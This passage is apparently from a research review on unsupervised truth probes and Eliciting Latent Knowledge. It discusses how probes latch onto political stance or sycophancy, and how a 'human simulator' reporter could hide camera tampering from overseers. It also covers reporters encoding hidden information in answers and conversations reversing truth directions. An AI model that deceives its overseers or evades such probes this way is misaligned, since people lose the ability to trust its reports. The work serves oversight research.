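The second remedy trains one probe on a weighted sum of two losses, the CCS loss on the unlabelled hard questions and a supervised loss on the number comparisons. In the two-feature model, the number comparisons mainly set the starting point. They have no political stance, so the supervised loss raises the weight on truth and leaves the weight on the rival feature unchanged. If the rival is twice as strong, the probe learns truth when the weight on truth is more than twice the weight on the rival by the time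 the CCS loss begins to have much effect. This assumes that the model represents the correctness of "51 is larger than 22" and that of a long solution along roughly the same direction.

The combination beat the other approaches in some cases, but not reliably. On Ctrl-Z, with imbalanced training sets and the larger model, adding unlabelled data lowered the score. The probe trained only on easy questions scored 0.87, while no combined method scored above 0.75.

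An earlier attempt by EleutherAI, a research group, also gained little. Its method, VINC-S, scores a direction by a weighted sum of four terms: high variance, similar scores for paraphrases of a statement, opposite scores for a statement and its negation, and separation of labelled true and false examples. A matrix calculation finds the best direction directly, so the method needs no random starting weights. The team trained it on Alice's easy questions in the quirky models and tested it on Bob's hard ones. Averaged over all layers, with a fixed frame around varied wordings, the best settings had an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the labels alone and 0.611 for variance and negation together. The team was surprised to find variance useful, while the negation term, the original idea behind CCS, made results worse.

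### Did salience cause the failures?

Canavan and colleagues hypothesise that sycophancy is more salient than punctuation or tense, based on the fact that it reduced accuracy more. As with political stance, this is circular, because they infer salience from the failures that salience is supposed to explain.

The experiments did test a related claim, that a fixed property of the texts and the model decides which feature the methods follow. If the wording of the prompt had steered the methods, they would have followed stance when asked about stance and correctness when asked about correctness. Instead, they followed stance more closely than correctness with both wordings. This is evidence that the prompt has little influence, but it doesn't show whether the fixed property is variance or something else.

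Variance does not easily explain the results of two of the methods. A zero-shot prompt has no probe and so no tie to break, yet Canavan and colleagues report the same failure on LIAR for all methods except the ensembles. The easy-to-hard probe learned its direction from number comparisons, which involve no political stance. It can still follow stance in two ways. First, if stance is much stronger than truth, a slight overlap between stance and the learned direction can let stance dominate the output. If stance is four times as strong, an overlap of 0.3 (as a cosine) is enough. That would be salience acting through a different mechanism. Second, the model may represent statements from one side of politics as more accurate, in which case the probe correctly reads a mistaken representation. The bootstrapped prompt that classified every liberal answer as correct suggests that the second possibility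 is a serious one, though this happened with the larger model and on claims that have no correct answer.

Work on other models supports parts of the sycophancy explanation. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, finds that Llama-3-8B-Instruct represents sycophantic agreement and factual agreement in distinct subspaces. This evidence comes from the geometry of the activations, so it doesn't depend on any probe having failed. It suggests that a probe could find agreement with a speaker instead of truth, but it doesn't show which of the two is stronger.

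*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that probes can fail to generalise for reasons other than salience. Its linear probes generalised well across five basic types of truth and most honesty benchmarks, but were close to guessing (an AUROC of about 0.55) when models changed their answers to match a user's stated beliefs. A single probe fitted to all the domains still did well, so a usable direction existed, and the probes trained on other data had recovered only part of it. Much the same may happen when a probe trained on number comparisons is tested on text containing a professor's opinion, whatever the relative variances.

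Canavan and colleagues could measure salience properly with little extra work, because they know which solution the professor backs in each problem and which solution is correct. Before training any probe, they could compute the share of the variance of the contrast differences that lies along each feature, then check whether these shares predict the losses in accuracy. The two-feature model predicts more specifically that the top component should follow truth alone while the rival feature is weaker, and switch to the rival once it is stronger. Varying how many problems mention the professor would show whether there is such a threshold. For unlabelled rivals, the eigenvalues that Schouten and Bloem compute can serve as a rougher check, since they are available before anyone scores a probe.

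### Failures without an alarm

Canavan and colleagues could see that their methods followed political stance because LIAR has labels for factual correctness, which a real user would lack. They warn that validating unsupervised methods on benchmarks like GSM8K would probably make the methods look better than they are. A flaw could then stay hidden until the method failed catastrophically, for example when used to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. They add that passing their own tests would not prove a method reliable, because real tasks may bring unforeseen difficulties.

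Some of the failures in these tests could be detected without truth labels. On LIAR, one could train the probe once with the prompt about political stance and once with the prompt about factual correctness. If the two probes labelled the statements almost identically, the method would be insensitive to the question in the prompt. Similarly, one could detect deference to the professor in the mathematics prompts by deleting him and counting how many answers change. These checks work only for a rival feature that someone already suspects, and they can't distinguish a probe that misses the model's belief from a model whose belief is biased.

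## Penalties on complex reporters in Eliciting Latent Knowledge

A year before CCS, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) analysed the idea of training a reader of a model's internal state on easy questions, in the hope that it will answer hard ones correctly. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, they did not limit the reader to a linear probe. They found two readers that fit every training answer equally well, only one of which is honest, and looked for a simplicity prior that would select the honest one. For each penalty they tried, they also described a case in which it selects the dishonest one.

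### The vault

Eliciting Latent Knowledge describes an AI system that guards a diamond. A learned model, the predictor, receives the camera's recording so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then looks for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. The video may look good because the diamond is safe, or because the actions swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. People can't follow the more complicated sequences, so they can't tell which is the case. But a predictor that correctly forecasts what a tampered camera will show must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation.

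The reporter is a second model that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People label only the cases they are sure about, for instance those in which a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. To make the analysis concrete, Christiano and colleagues assume that the person and the predictor each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which ones depend on which. The person's net has variables such as "the diamond is in the room", while the predictor's may have the contents of each point in space. At least two reporters then match all the labels:

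- The direct translator works out the value of the person's variables from the predictor's variables, and answers from those.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor's state, and answers what a person who saw them would conclude.

The two reporters' answers differ only where people would be fooled. If a thief replaces the diamond with a perfect fake, the direct translator answers that it is gone and the human simulator answers that it is there. The simulator's answers are also a truth-like feature, so a consistency loss doesn't separate the two reporters.

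Any systematic mistake in the labels favours the simulator over the translator, because only the simulator reproduces it. Christiano and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming perfect labels.

Labelling harder cases doesn't remove the tie. A person who secretly operates the vault knows what happened and can label cases that would fool an onlooker. But a reporter can then simulate a more careful onlooker, one who checks for every trick the operator could have thought of. AI assistants could help the operator understand more, but the reporter could then simulate the assisted operator. The tie remains as long as the predictor knows something that the best-informed labeller doesn't. The penalties are meant to break it. When two reporters have equal loss on the labels, training on the sum of loss and penalty selects the one with the lower penalty.

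### Complexity

The direct translator is probably simpler than the human simulator, because it only has to define the person's concepts, while the simulator must contain their entire model of the world, including how those concepts affect one another. Training a separate reporter for a single question can widen this gap, since the translator then needs only a few definitions and the simulator still needs the whole model.

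In the counterexample, the predictor gets larger but the person's model stays the same. The simulator's length depends on the person's model, so it does not change. The translator's length depends on how far the predictor's variables are from the person's concepts. If the predictor reasons about molecules, then atoms, then fields, the rule that turns its state into "there are two people in the room" may get longer each time. Christiano and colleagues concede that physics could not keep providing new layers, but they expect other mismatches to have the same effect.

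Eliciting Latent Knowledge works through an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People in this world see only the number of live cells in each large block, and explain these counts by a few kinds of object, such as one that moves diagonally. The translator must store the exact cell pattern of each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator's length grows more slowly because it stores how the objects behave.

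The numbers below are illustrative and don't come from Christiano and colleagues. There are five kinds of object, and their patterns have no regularities, so the translator needs one bit per cell. The person's rules take 2,000 bits, plus the bits needed to write each object's size in binary.

| Cells per object | Direct translator (bits) | Human simulator (bits) | A complexity penalty selects |
|---|---|---|---|
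| 100 | 500 | 2,035 | translator |
| 400 | 2,000 | 2,045 | translator |
| 900 | 4,500 | 2,050 | simulator |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 2,070 | simulator |

The ranking flips at about 410 cells per object. If the reporter has to answer questions about only one kind of object, the translator stays ahead until about 2,060 cells, so narrower questions delay the flip but don't prevent it. Highly repetitive patterns would delay it further, and if the predictor's concepts matched the person's, the ranking might never flip.

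### Why small weights measure something else

Christiano and colleagues use the squared length of the reporter's weights as a stand-in for complexity in their pseudocode, but warn that it is probably not the most realistic choice. The simplicity prior for linear probes used the same quantity. A linear probe, however, only computes one weighted sum, so truth must already lie along a direction in the activations, and the size of the weights the probe needs depends on how much the activations vary along that direction. In the Game of Life, the translator is long because it has to recognise a pattern among thousands of cells, and making the cells' activations larger would not make it shorter.

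Restricting a probe to one weighted sum severely limits its complexity. This rules out any complex translator, as well as any human simulator that does its own reasoning. The probe can still act as a human simulator if the predictor has already computed what a person would conclude, which is plausible for a model trained on human text.

Christiano and colleagues argue that if a single neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room, interpretability researchers, who study a network's internal workings, should be able to find it by searching with a simplicity penalty. They could still confuse it with a neuron that represents whether people think the diamond is in the room. In the hardest case, the rule for reading a human concept off the network is longer than the description of the network, and the structure that researchers are looking for can more or less come from the reporter itself.

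The quirky models of Mallen and colleagues could not be used to test the counterexample in the table, because a linear probe could read the correct answers from their middle layers, so the translation was short.

### Computation time

A penalty on computation time targets a different weakness of the human simulator, which must infer a whole scene from the video even to answer a simple question. The translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done, and the time this saves may grow as the predictor does more inference.

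Christiano and colleagues then consider a predictor with $10^{13}$ variables, where answering almost any question might require reading many of them. If the training questions need only easy inference from the video, the simulator's running time stays fixed as the predictor grows, so it eventually becomes faster than the direct translator.

Some inferences are too hard to make from the video alone, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form. Training on them would penalise the simulator, but only if the predictor already represents the message. Otherwise, the translator can't answer either. The penalty therefore needs training questions whose answers are hard to infer from the video, that people can still label with confidence, and whose answers the predictor has already computed. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a dataset, and they consider this counterexample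 much less discouraging than the one about length.

It might also be enough for honesty to be a useful shortcut. If the fastest reporter contained a direct translator along with some misleading tricks, one could try to learn those parts separately and discard the tricks. Eliciting Latent Knowledge describes it as plausible, though less than 50% likely, that improved penalties could bring about this situation.

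### Dependence on late results

The predictor computes the predicted video last, so it must already have worked out what happens to the diamond. This makes a reporter that relies on the video suspicious. One can therefore penalize the reporter for all the computation that produced the activations it reads. The penalty must also include the reporter's own computation, because otherwise it could read only the inputs and redo the predictor's work without penalty.

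If a thief hides a theft behind a fake screen that later rips, the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has computed whether the rip will show.

The order can also be the reverse:

1. A thief rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and intends to steal the diamond only if nobody can notice.
2. At this stage of the computation, the predictor has not yet settled whether the theft takes place.
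3. It is already clear that people will believe the diamond is safe.
4. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so answers "safe" here. The translator must wait for more computation, and pays for it.

The penalty favors this shortcut if it saves any time on the training set. Mallen and colleagues' rule of choosing the earliest informative layer for their probes rests on a similar hope and has the same weakness, because a layer could represent what people will believe before any layer represents what is true.

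### Fitting only one predictor

The translator is specific to one predictor. If we rearrange that predictor's variables, the translator gives meaningless answers, while the simulator keeps working as long as it can find the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore considered a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors a reporter works with. The justification is that a translator's definitions also describe the predictor, so describing both may take few more bits than describing the predictor alone.

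A human simulator can avoid this penalty by memorising the predictor it expects, running a quick check, and answering nonsense if the check fails. Memorising adds few bits when the predictor has many variables but a short description. The rules of the Game of Life fit in 18 bits, one for each combination of a cell's state and its number of live neighbours. In the row with 900 cells, that adds 18 bits to the simulator's 2,050, still far below the translator's 4,500. The predictor also needs a description of the starting grid, which could be long, and Christiano and colleagues say the question isn't completely settled.

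### Consistency across many situations

A human simulator can give a believable answer to each question and still produce strange patterns over many of them. In an example from the report, an innocuous-looking action, such as reading one memory location repeatedly, often leads to tampering. Given this action, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence of the diamond, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People see no significance in the action and think tampering and a successful defence are equally likely.

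The simulator's reports have to account for how often the diamond looks safe. It reports tampering in 25% of these cases and a successful defence in another 25%, but both in only 0.5%, whereas independent events at those rates would coincide in about 6%. The translator reports them in 49% and 1% of cases, with no such correlation. Penalising the odd correlation would favour the translator.

A dishonest reporter could start from the simulator's answers and adjust them until the correlation disappears. It would first have to learn where people's expectations go wrong, which seems to require running the predictor many times. But a model only twice the size of the person's might reveal the same errors, with negligible extra computation if the predictor is $10^{12}$ times larger. The adjusted answers could even pass the checks better than honest ones, because honest answers don't hide the real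 mistakes in people's expectations. Christiano and colleagues call their argument far from watertight, but it still gives a reason to doubt that adding consistency rules would fix CCS.

### Proposals from the prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which had published the report, offered prizes for new solutions. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* required each entry to handle every counterexample described by then. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes, and gives a counterexample for each main family of entries.

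The proposal closest to a simplicity prior is to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors and penalise only the change from each reporter to the next. If each new predictor in the worked example adds 25 cells to every object's pattern, updating the translator takes 125 bits per step, while switching to the simulator takes about 2,000 bits at once. The penalty therefore still favours the translator past 410 cells, even though it is the longer program. Many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because that takes only small updates.

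The counterexample is a predictor that develops a new way of predicting. It might begin to model moving objects as well as cells, and average the two forecasts, with little weight on the new one at first. The translator then needs a complete second set of definitions, which can't be added gradually. If that set takes 4,500 bits, adding a simulator for the new part takes less than half as many. Training could then produce a hybrid that accurately reports the information the predictor holds in the old form and repeats human opinion about the rest.

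Several entries limited which activations a reporter may read. If the reporter chooses them freely, the penalty fails again in the rigged camera case, since the reporter may need fewer activations to work out what people will believe than to work out what is true. If the choice is fixed, the penalty fails when the predictor stores facts in unpredictable places, for example as notes listed in the order it made them. Hiding a random subset of the activations works only if the simulator needs more of them than the translator does.

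Other entries compress the predictor's state so that it still holds enough information to answer questions but no longer reveals the video. A compressor could do this by simulating the person's beliefs and storing them. The Alignment Research Center doubts that this is always computationally feasible, and expects that in practice the best compressor would mix translation with simulation.

*ELK contest submission route understanding through the human* makes the model predict the video from the reporter's answers alone, so a human simulator, which discards much of what the model knows, should lead to worse predictions. The Alignment Research Center's objection to reporters trained to be useful to another AI also bears on this design. On questions where people have no firm opinion, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon, a reporter can use its answers as a code, so they can give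 the other model plenty of information without being true.

Looking for signs of human simulation inside the reporter fails because, as the table shows, a simulator can be much shorter than the translator. With 10,000 cells per object, a simulator could use almost 48,000 extra bits to hide those signs and still be shorter.

### One conceivable failure, or the usual outcome

Christiano and colleagues reject a proposal if someone can describe a possible predictor that defeats it, however improbable. They fear that a method that works on human-level systems could fail soon afterwards, with little warning or time to replace it. Simple imaginary predictors also let them test many ideas quickly on paper. Christiano put the chance that a solution that works in the worst case exists at perhaps 50%.

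This standard shows that a simplicity prior can fail, but not how often it would. A defender could reply that real networks may mostly use the same concepts as people, so the translation stays short and the upper rows of the table apply. Christiano and colleagues accept that this is possible, but find it equally possible that language models do some of their thinking in ways that have no short explanation, and do more of it as they improve.

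One could test this by training reporters of increasing size on the same activations with labelled data, recording the smallest one that reaches a given accuracy, and repeating this for larger models. If the required size grew quickly, the simplicity prior would be losing its advantage. If it stayed small, the result would be harder to interpret, because on questions people can answer, a reporter may be small because it tracks human opinion. The test therefore needs questions where the experimenters know the truth but an informed observer would get it wrong.

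Christiano and colleagues recommend that anyone who must act without a solution train many reporters with different penalties and data, and distrust an action if any of them reports tampering. A reporter that fails on new cases most likely behaves like a human simulator, which would report nothing wrong, so even one alarm deserves attention. Consensus weighting, which Canavan and colleagues tried on their probes, does the opposite by flipping a probe that disagrees with the majority. Relying on any single alarm stops working if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another. Christiano and colleagues also expect it to fail almost certainly for large enough models that have learned to search for good plans.

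## Would truth still stand out in stronger models?

Christiano and colleagues looked for the worst case, while Collin Burns, the lead author of the CCS paper, asked in December 2022 what the networks people actually build are likely to contain. He expected truth to be fairly easy to find inside a future language model that knows things no person knows.

### Why Burns expected it to

Burns first argues that truth is a useful feature for a model that predicts text. True text tends to be followed by more true text, so a model can predict better if it tracks whether the text so far is true, just as it can if it tracks whether a review is positive. Models often represent useful features as directions in activation space, and researchers have found such directions for sentiment and for relations between words.

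Burns then extended this to questions that people can't answer. Suppose a prompt contains a series of very hard questions with correct answers. A strong enough model should continue with correct answers to similar questions, which requires it to represent whether the speaker is right. Burns conceded that this might need help, such as a prompt that makes a truthful superhuman speaker seem possible. He put the chance that strong models would represent truth in this sense at about 75–80%, but most of that depended on allowing such help. A commenter working on Eliciting Latent Knowledge thought this was more likely than not, at least for some time past human level. The commenter's open question was whether the truth is simpler to decode than whatever answer gives the lowest training loss, which is the earlier comparison between the direct translator and the human simulator.

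Burns also expected a model to represent only a few truth-like features consistently. On a random question, it might represent whether an answer is true and whether people would call it true, but probably not whether Bill Gates in particular would call it true, unless the prompt mentioned him. One could then list the candidates by training a CCS probe, then another whose answers are uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Choosing one of eight candidates takes three bits of information, and choosing one of 1,024 takes ten. Burns expected to need between one and three bits.

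Burns worried that CCS wasn't reliable yet, though he thought this could be fixed. He also worried that a model might have superhuman knowledge that it never connects to language. MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, has superhuman concepts of this kind. And a model trained on human text will presumably represent what a person would say, which CCS might find instead of the model's belief. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 represented roughly what a person would say and nothing beyond it. If he was right, the early successes of CCS reflected how salient human opinion is on questions where human opinion is correct. He also assumed that the model does not actively obscure its representations.

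### Telling the candidates apart without labels

Burns suggested two ways to supply the missing bits. One uses questions that only a superhuman model can answer. On these questions, a feature for human opinion should not clearly favor true or false, while a feature for the model's belief should.

The CCS loss already rewards this difference. A probe that gives both texts of a pair the same output has a loss of at least 0.2 on that question. If people are undecided on a fifth of the training questions, a probe for human opinion has an average loss of at least 0.04, while a probe for the model's belief can get close to zero, so the two are no longer tied.

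This advantage is easy to lose. A probe's output on real activations is rarely exactly 50%, and larger probe weights turn a slight leaning into a confident answer. The test also fails when people are confident and wrong. Someone who sees a perfect fake in the vault is sure the diamond is safe, so the probe for human opinion gets a low loss there too.

Burns's other test is for a feature that represents what a misaligned AI would say. He hopes that such an AI has to keep track of its own lies. If so, the questions on which the two candidates disagree should be easier to predict from the activations that produce the liar's answers than from those that produce the honest ones. This test may not work for a simulated agent that is sincerely mistaken, because it has no lies to keep track of.

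### Many simulated agents

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind replied to this argument in December 2023. They expect the models behind superintelligent agents to simulate many other agents, some also superintelligent, and to represent those agents' knowledge much as they represent their own. A misaligned system would probably have a good model of an aligned one. It might also represent a near copy of itself that is wrong about the claim in question, because it is useful to reason about what would follow if one were wrong. Networks can store far more features than they have dimensions, so the team saw no reason to expect only a few candidates.

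Suppose a model can represent agents that are just like itself except that each is wrong about a different subset of 20 claims. There are $2^{20}$ subsets, or about a million candidates, so selecting one takes 20 bits. Those bits are the answers to the 20 claims, so anyone who could supply them would not need the probe.

The team also expects the candidate features to depend on the prompt. Some may appear only under a particular prompt, and the model's own knowledge may not appear under every prompt. Burns made an exception for features that the prompt brings up. In the experiments with Alice, a stated opinion was enough to give the probes a new target, so the exception may cover a large share of real text.

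They also doubt that a strong model's beliefs would be very consistent, because assigning coherent probabilities to many claims takes an enormous amount of computation. If they are right, a simple simulated opinion could achieve a lower CCS loss than the model's own beliefs.

Five of the six authors pooled their credences and thought it more than 95% likely that CCS would not directly help implement alignment strategies, and about 70% likely that the same was true of unsupervised consistency-based methods in general. But they found it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from the knowledge of agents they simulate. A method could use this only by searching for whatever marks the difference, and the team had tried to think of such a method without success.

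### Five conditions

Neither side could settle this with the models of the time. But the dispute helps to identify what would have to be true before salience became a reason to trust an unsupervised probe:

1. The model computes whether the inputs in question are true.
2. Truth is more salient than every rival feature on the prompts in use.
3. That order survives scaling and further training.
4. Neither the author of the prompt nor the model can change it.
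5. If a rival won anyway, somebody would notice.

Most of the newer evidence comes from labelled probes on openly available models with at most 70 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the strongest systems of 2026. Labelled probes can show that a truth direction exists and where it stops working, but not whether an unsupervised probe would select that direction.

### Does the model compute truth for these inputs?

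Truth does still stand out for simple facts. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang et al., 2025) trained four kinds of probe on labelled statements about animals, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. All four separated true from false perfectly. On a copy of the model with random weights, their AUROCs were only 0.50 to 0.58, so the probes relied on something the model had learned in pretraining. Probes trained on simple statements also worked on exam and trivia questions. The model sampled 20 answers to each trivia question, and 55% of the answers were correct. A probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct.

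The signal weakens when the model has to combine several intermediate results. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, wrote statements that take increasing numbers of steps to check. The simplest are about which country a city is in, while a harder one might be that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany. All of them require the same knowledge of where cities are, so missing facts can't explain a difference in the signal.

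On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the simplest statements also worked on their negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and", but it did much worse on counting. A probe trained on counting statements about two cities began to do worse at lists of three, and its AUROC was only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained directly on five cities reached 0.82. Probes trained on sums with one operation likewise did badly on sums with two and worse on sums with three.

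Poulis and colleagues looked only for linear features at the last token, and they did not compare the probes with the model's own answers. The model may therefore represent the answer elsewhere, or may not have computed it. In either case, truth can't break a tie between linear probes at that position, and the strongest other feature there will break it instead.

None of these experiments tests the hardest case, questions whose answers nobody can check, because people supplied all the labels. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture an overlap between facts and widely accepted beliefs, so their results are compatible with Burns's guess that models represent roughly what a person would say.

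The evidence is also mixed for Burns's starting point, that a general truth feature is useful to the model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes an experiment that pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along various truth directions while the model compared right and wrong answers to factual questions. Most directions specific to one kind of truth slightly raised the model's preference for right answers, but the direction common to all kinds slightly lowered it. The general direction also included variation related to sycophancy, which may have made it unsuitable for a test of plain facts. Still, a direction can classify well without the model using it, and the argument from usefulness applies only to directions the model uses.

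### Does truth outweigh its rivals?

The earlier experiments on random words, stated opinions and political leaning already show that probes often find another feature instead of truth. Work on truth directions identifies a further competing feature, which comes from the grammar of the sentence.

Poulis and colleagues compared two directions that both separate true from false statements. One works whether or not a statement contains "not". The other gives the right answer on affirmative statements and the opposite answer on negated ones, which makes it the exclusive-or of truth and negation. They measured how much of the variance related to truth each direction explained in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers:

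| Layer | General truth direction | Direction that reverses under negation |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | about 0.10 | about 0.38 |
| 12 | about 0.33 | about 0.33 |
| Middle layers | larger | shrinking |

From layer 4 onward, probes trained on affirmative statements classified new affirmative statements almost perfectly, but between layers 4 and 10 they classified true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

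Both directions would presumably satisfy the CCS loss, since both features flip within each pair. A probe that followed the reversing direction would score 50% on a dataset with equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements. In the early layers, the reversing direction is also the stronger of the two.

This comparison measures variance independently of what any probe picks. The argument from salience depends on such measurements, which are rarely made. But the comparison covers only variance related to truth. It ranks two versions of truth by variance and doesn't compare either with topic, length or a speaker's opinion.

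The prompt also affects which direction represents truth. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on bare statements and on the same statements introduced by "Is the following correct?". For simple facts, the two probes pointed in almost perpendicular directions. But probes trained under differently worded instructions were closely aligned with one another, so the change seems fairly stable across wordings. Asking for an evaluation also helped probes trained on two-step arithmetic generalize to simple facts.

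How many directions compete is still in dispute. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes trained on different tasks have little in common and often fail on one another's tasks. Combining several probes did not fix this, and the paper concludes that language models probably have several incompatible geometries of truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* disputes part of that inference. Activations of a model with 8,192 dimensions varied mainly along fewer than 100 of them, so two probes can differ in thousands of entries that hardly affect their output. It proposes a similarity measure that weights each direction by how much the data vary along it:

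$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two probes' weights and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. The result is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test questions. This correlation accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

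Even by this better measure, there are many candidates. The same study extracted five perpendicular directions that each separated true from false across every kind of truth it tested. After removing these and the directions that several kinds shared, it still found four directions for each kind that were accurate on that kind and near chance on the others. The five general directions may all express one feature, as Roger's perpendicular probes probably did. The specific ones are real rivals to truth, because they agree with it on one kind of question but not on others.

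### Larger models and further training

Bao and colleagues provide the best evidence that truth becomes easier to find as models improve. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and inventors, and tested them on the negated versions.

| Model | Topics on which the probes carried over to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
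| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

They also measured how far apart the true and false statements were at every layer, relative to the spread within each group. For Llama 3.1 8B, this ratio peaked clearly in an early-middle layer. For Llama 2 7B, it did so only for translations from Spanish. The ratio measures salience, though computing it requires labels, and it was higher in Llama 3.1 8B, the better model.

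The trend is less secure than it looks in the table. A probe counted as carrying over if its AUROC exceeded 0.5, so doing slightly better than guessing was enough. For the three smaller models, Bao and colleagues took activations from layer 12 or 13. In Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues found that the reversing direction is about as strong as the general one around those layers, and that the general one is stronger in later layers. The two failures on that model might disappear if the probes used activations from a few layers later. If so, the differences between models would be partly due to where each model finishes its processing, and less due to capability.

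Post-training can make truth stand out either more or less. The 70-billion-parameter Llama gained a topic in its instruction-tuned version. But *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tested whether probes trained on other kinds of truth could separate honest answers from answers that a model had changed to please the user. Their AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 8B and 70B, and only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. Qwen models behaved similarly. Post-training had moved sycophantic falsehoods further from the other kinds, which left the probes close to chance.

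The change matters because sycophantic answers are among the falsehoods people would most like such a probe to catch. It also weakens any argument that a ranking of features measured on a pretrained model, the only kind Canavan and colleagues tested, will hold for the product built from it. But further training might also help truth stand out. A commenter on the DeepMind team's post argued that a pretrained model only simulates the people who wrote its training text, so it has no belief of its own to find. On that view, a feature for the model's own belief could appear only after further training has given the model a consistent character.

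### A conversation can reverse the direction

Even if truth were the most salient feature of a trained model, the direction representing it might change meaning while the model is in use. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly using the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They trained a probe on labelled yes-no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum. In some versions, the prompt declared "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, so that the probe would not just learn which answer the model was about to give.

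They then inserted one of two finished conversations before the questions. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Another model or a scriptwriter wrote the conversations, and Gemma only read them, with the model's side presented as its own. The table gives the percentage of questions that Gemma itself answered correctly, according to the experimenters' labels.

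| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | 0 |

The probe's scores reversed along with the answers. On questions about the topic of the conversation, wrong answers now scored as more true than right ones, while general facts scored about the same as before. The labels for consciousness are debatable, but those for chakras are less so. A real conversation with Gemma had a similar effect. When the script had two models argue for and against being conscious, the activations swung back and forth with each speaker. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect.

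Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-playing and see no need to assume that the model's knowledge has changed. Their interpretation closely fits the DeepMind team's reply. If the direction tracks what the current character would call true, it is a truth-like feature, and the conversation determines which character's view it tracks.

Salience gives no protection here, because variance does not depend on sign. Suppose a direction follows truth on 90% of questions and reverses on the other 10%. If the answers are balanced in both groups, the variance along that direction is the same as it would be without the reversal. The direction can remain the most salient feature in the dataset while a probe along it is wrong on a tenth of the questions, all of them on the topic that somebody has been talking about.

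CCS did worse than the labelled probe. Lampinen and colleagues trained it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that reached at least 90% accuracy on new general facts without a conversation. After the conversations, these probes often scored below chance on both the relevant topics and general facts. Many probes that had passed the same accuracy test were therefore poor substitutes for the labelled one in longer contexts.

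The effect grew with model size. It was small in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma, clear in the 12-billion one, and somewhat stronger in the largest. The smallest model may be worse at using a long context. Developers want models to adapt to context, so stronger models are unlikely to lose this ability. Larger models may therefore have a truth direction that is cleaner on isolated statements but also easier to redirect.

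Whoever writes the prompt, including a model that writes part of its own context, can therefore change what a direction means as well as how strong it is. There is very little evidence on whether a model would do this deliberately. Burns assumed that models would not, and Canavan and colleagues say their tests do not cover scheming models that interfere with elicitation.

Truth might stop standing out without any intent. Training could reduce the variance along the truth direction without changing the model's answers, because later layers can compensate. If a developer penalised outputs that a probe classified as false, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the truth direction or moving truth elsewhere.

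### Would anyone notice?

Some wrong directions that win the tie-break are easy to catch without labels. The direction that reverses under negation makes a probe accept both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", so comparing its scores for a statement and its negation exposes it. The check that Burns proposed for human opinion is harder to apply, because it relies on a probe that follows human opinion being undecided where people are undecided. In tests by Canavan and colleagues, the unsupervised methods stayed confident about political claims that have no correct answer. A confident score on a hard question is therefore little evidence of whether the probe is following human opinion or something better informed.

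Checking a probe on trusted questions can also mislead. In the conversations with Gemma, the labelled probe was still nearly as good as before on general facts while it was wrong about the subject under discussion. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* recommends training detectors on the most diverse data available, but warns that new kinds of deception may still evade them.

We can easily test for this sort of drift without labels by asking the model the same question with and without the conversation and flagging any answer that the probe classifies differently. This works only for questions that make sense without their context. It can't check whether an agent hid something during a long session, for example, because removing the session also removes the evidence. Lampinen and colleagues found that the drift is partly reversible. After the chakra conversation, they added an exchange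 in which the user asks for a review and the model criticises its earlier replies. The probe's scores on chakra questions moved much of the way back towards the correct answers, but its scores on general facts got somewhat worse.
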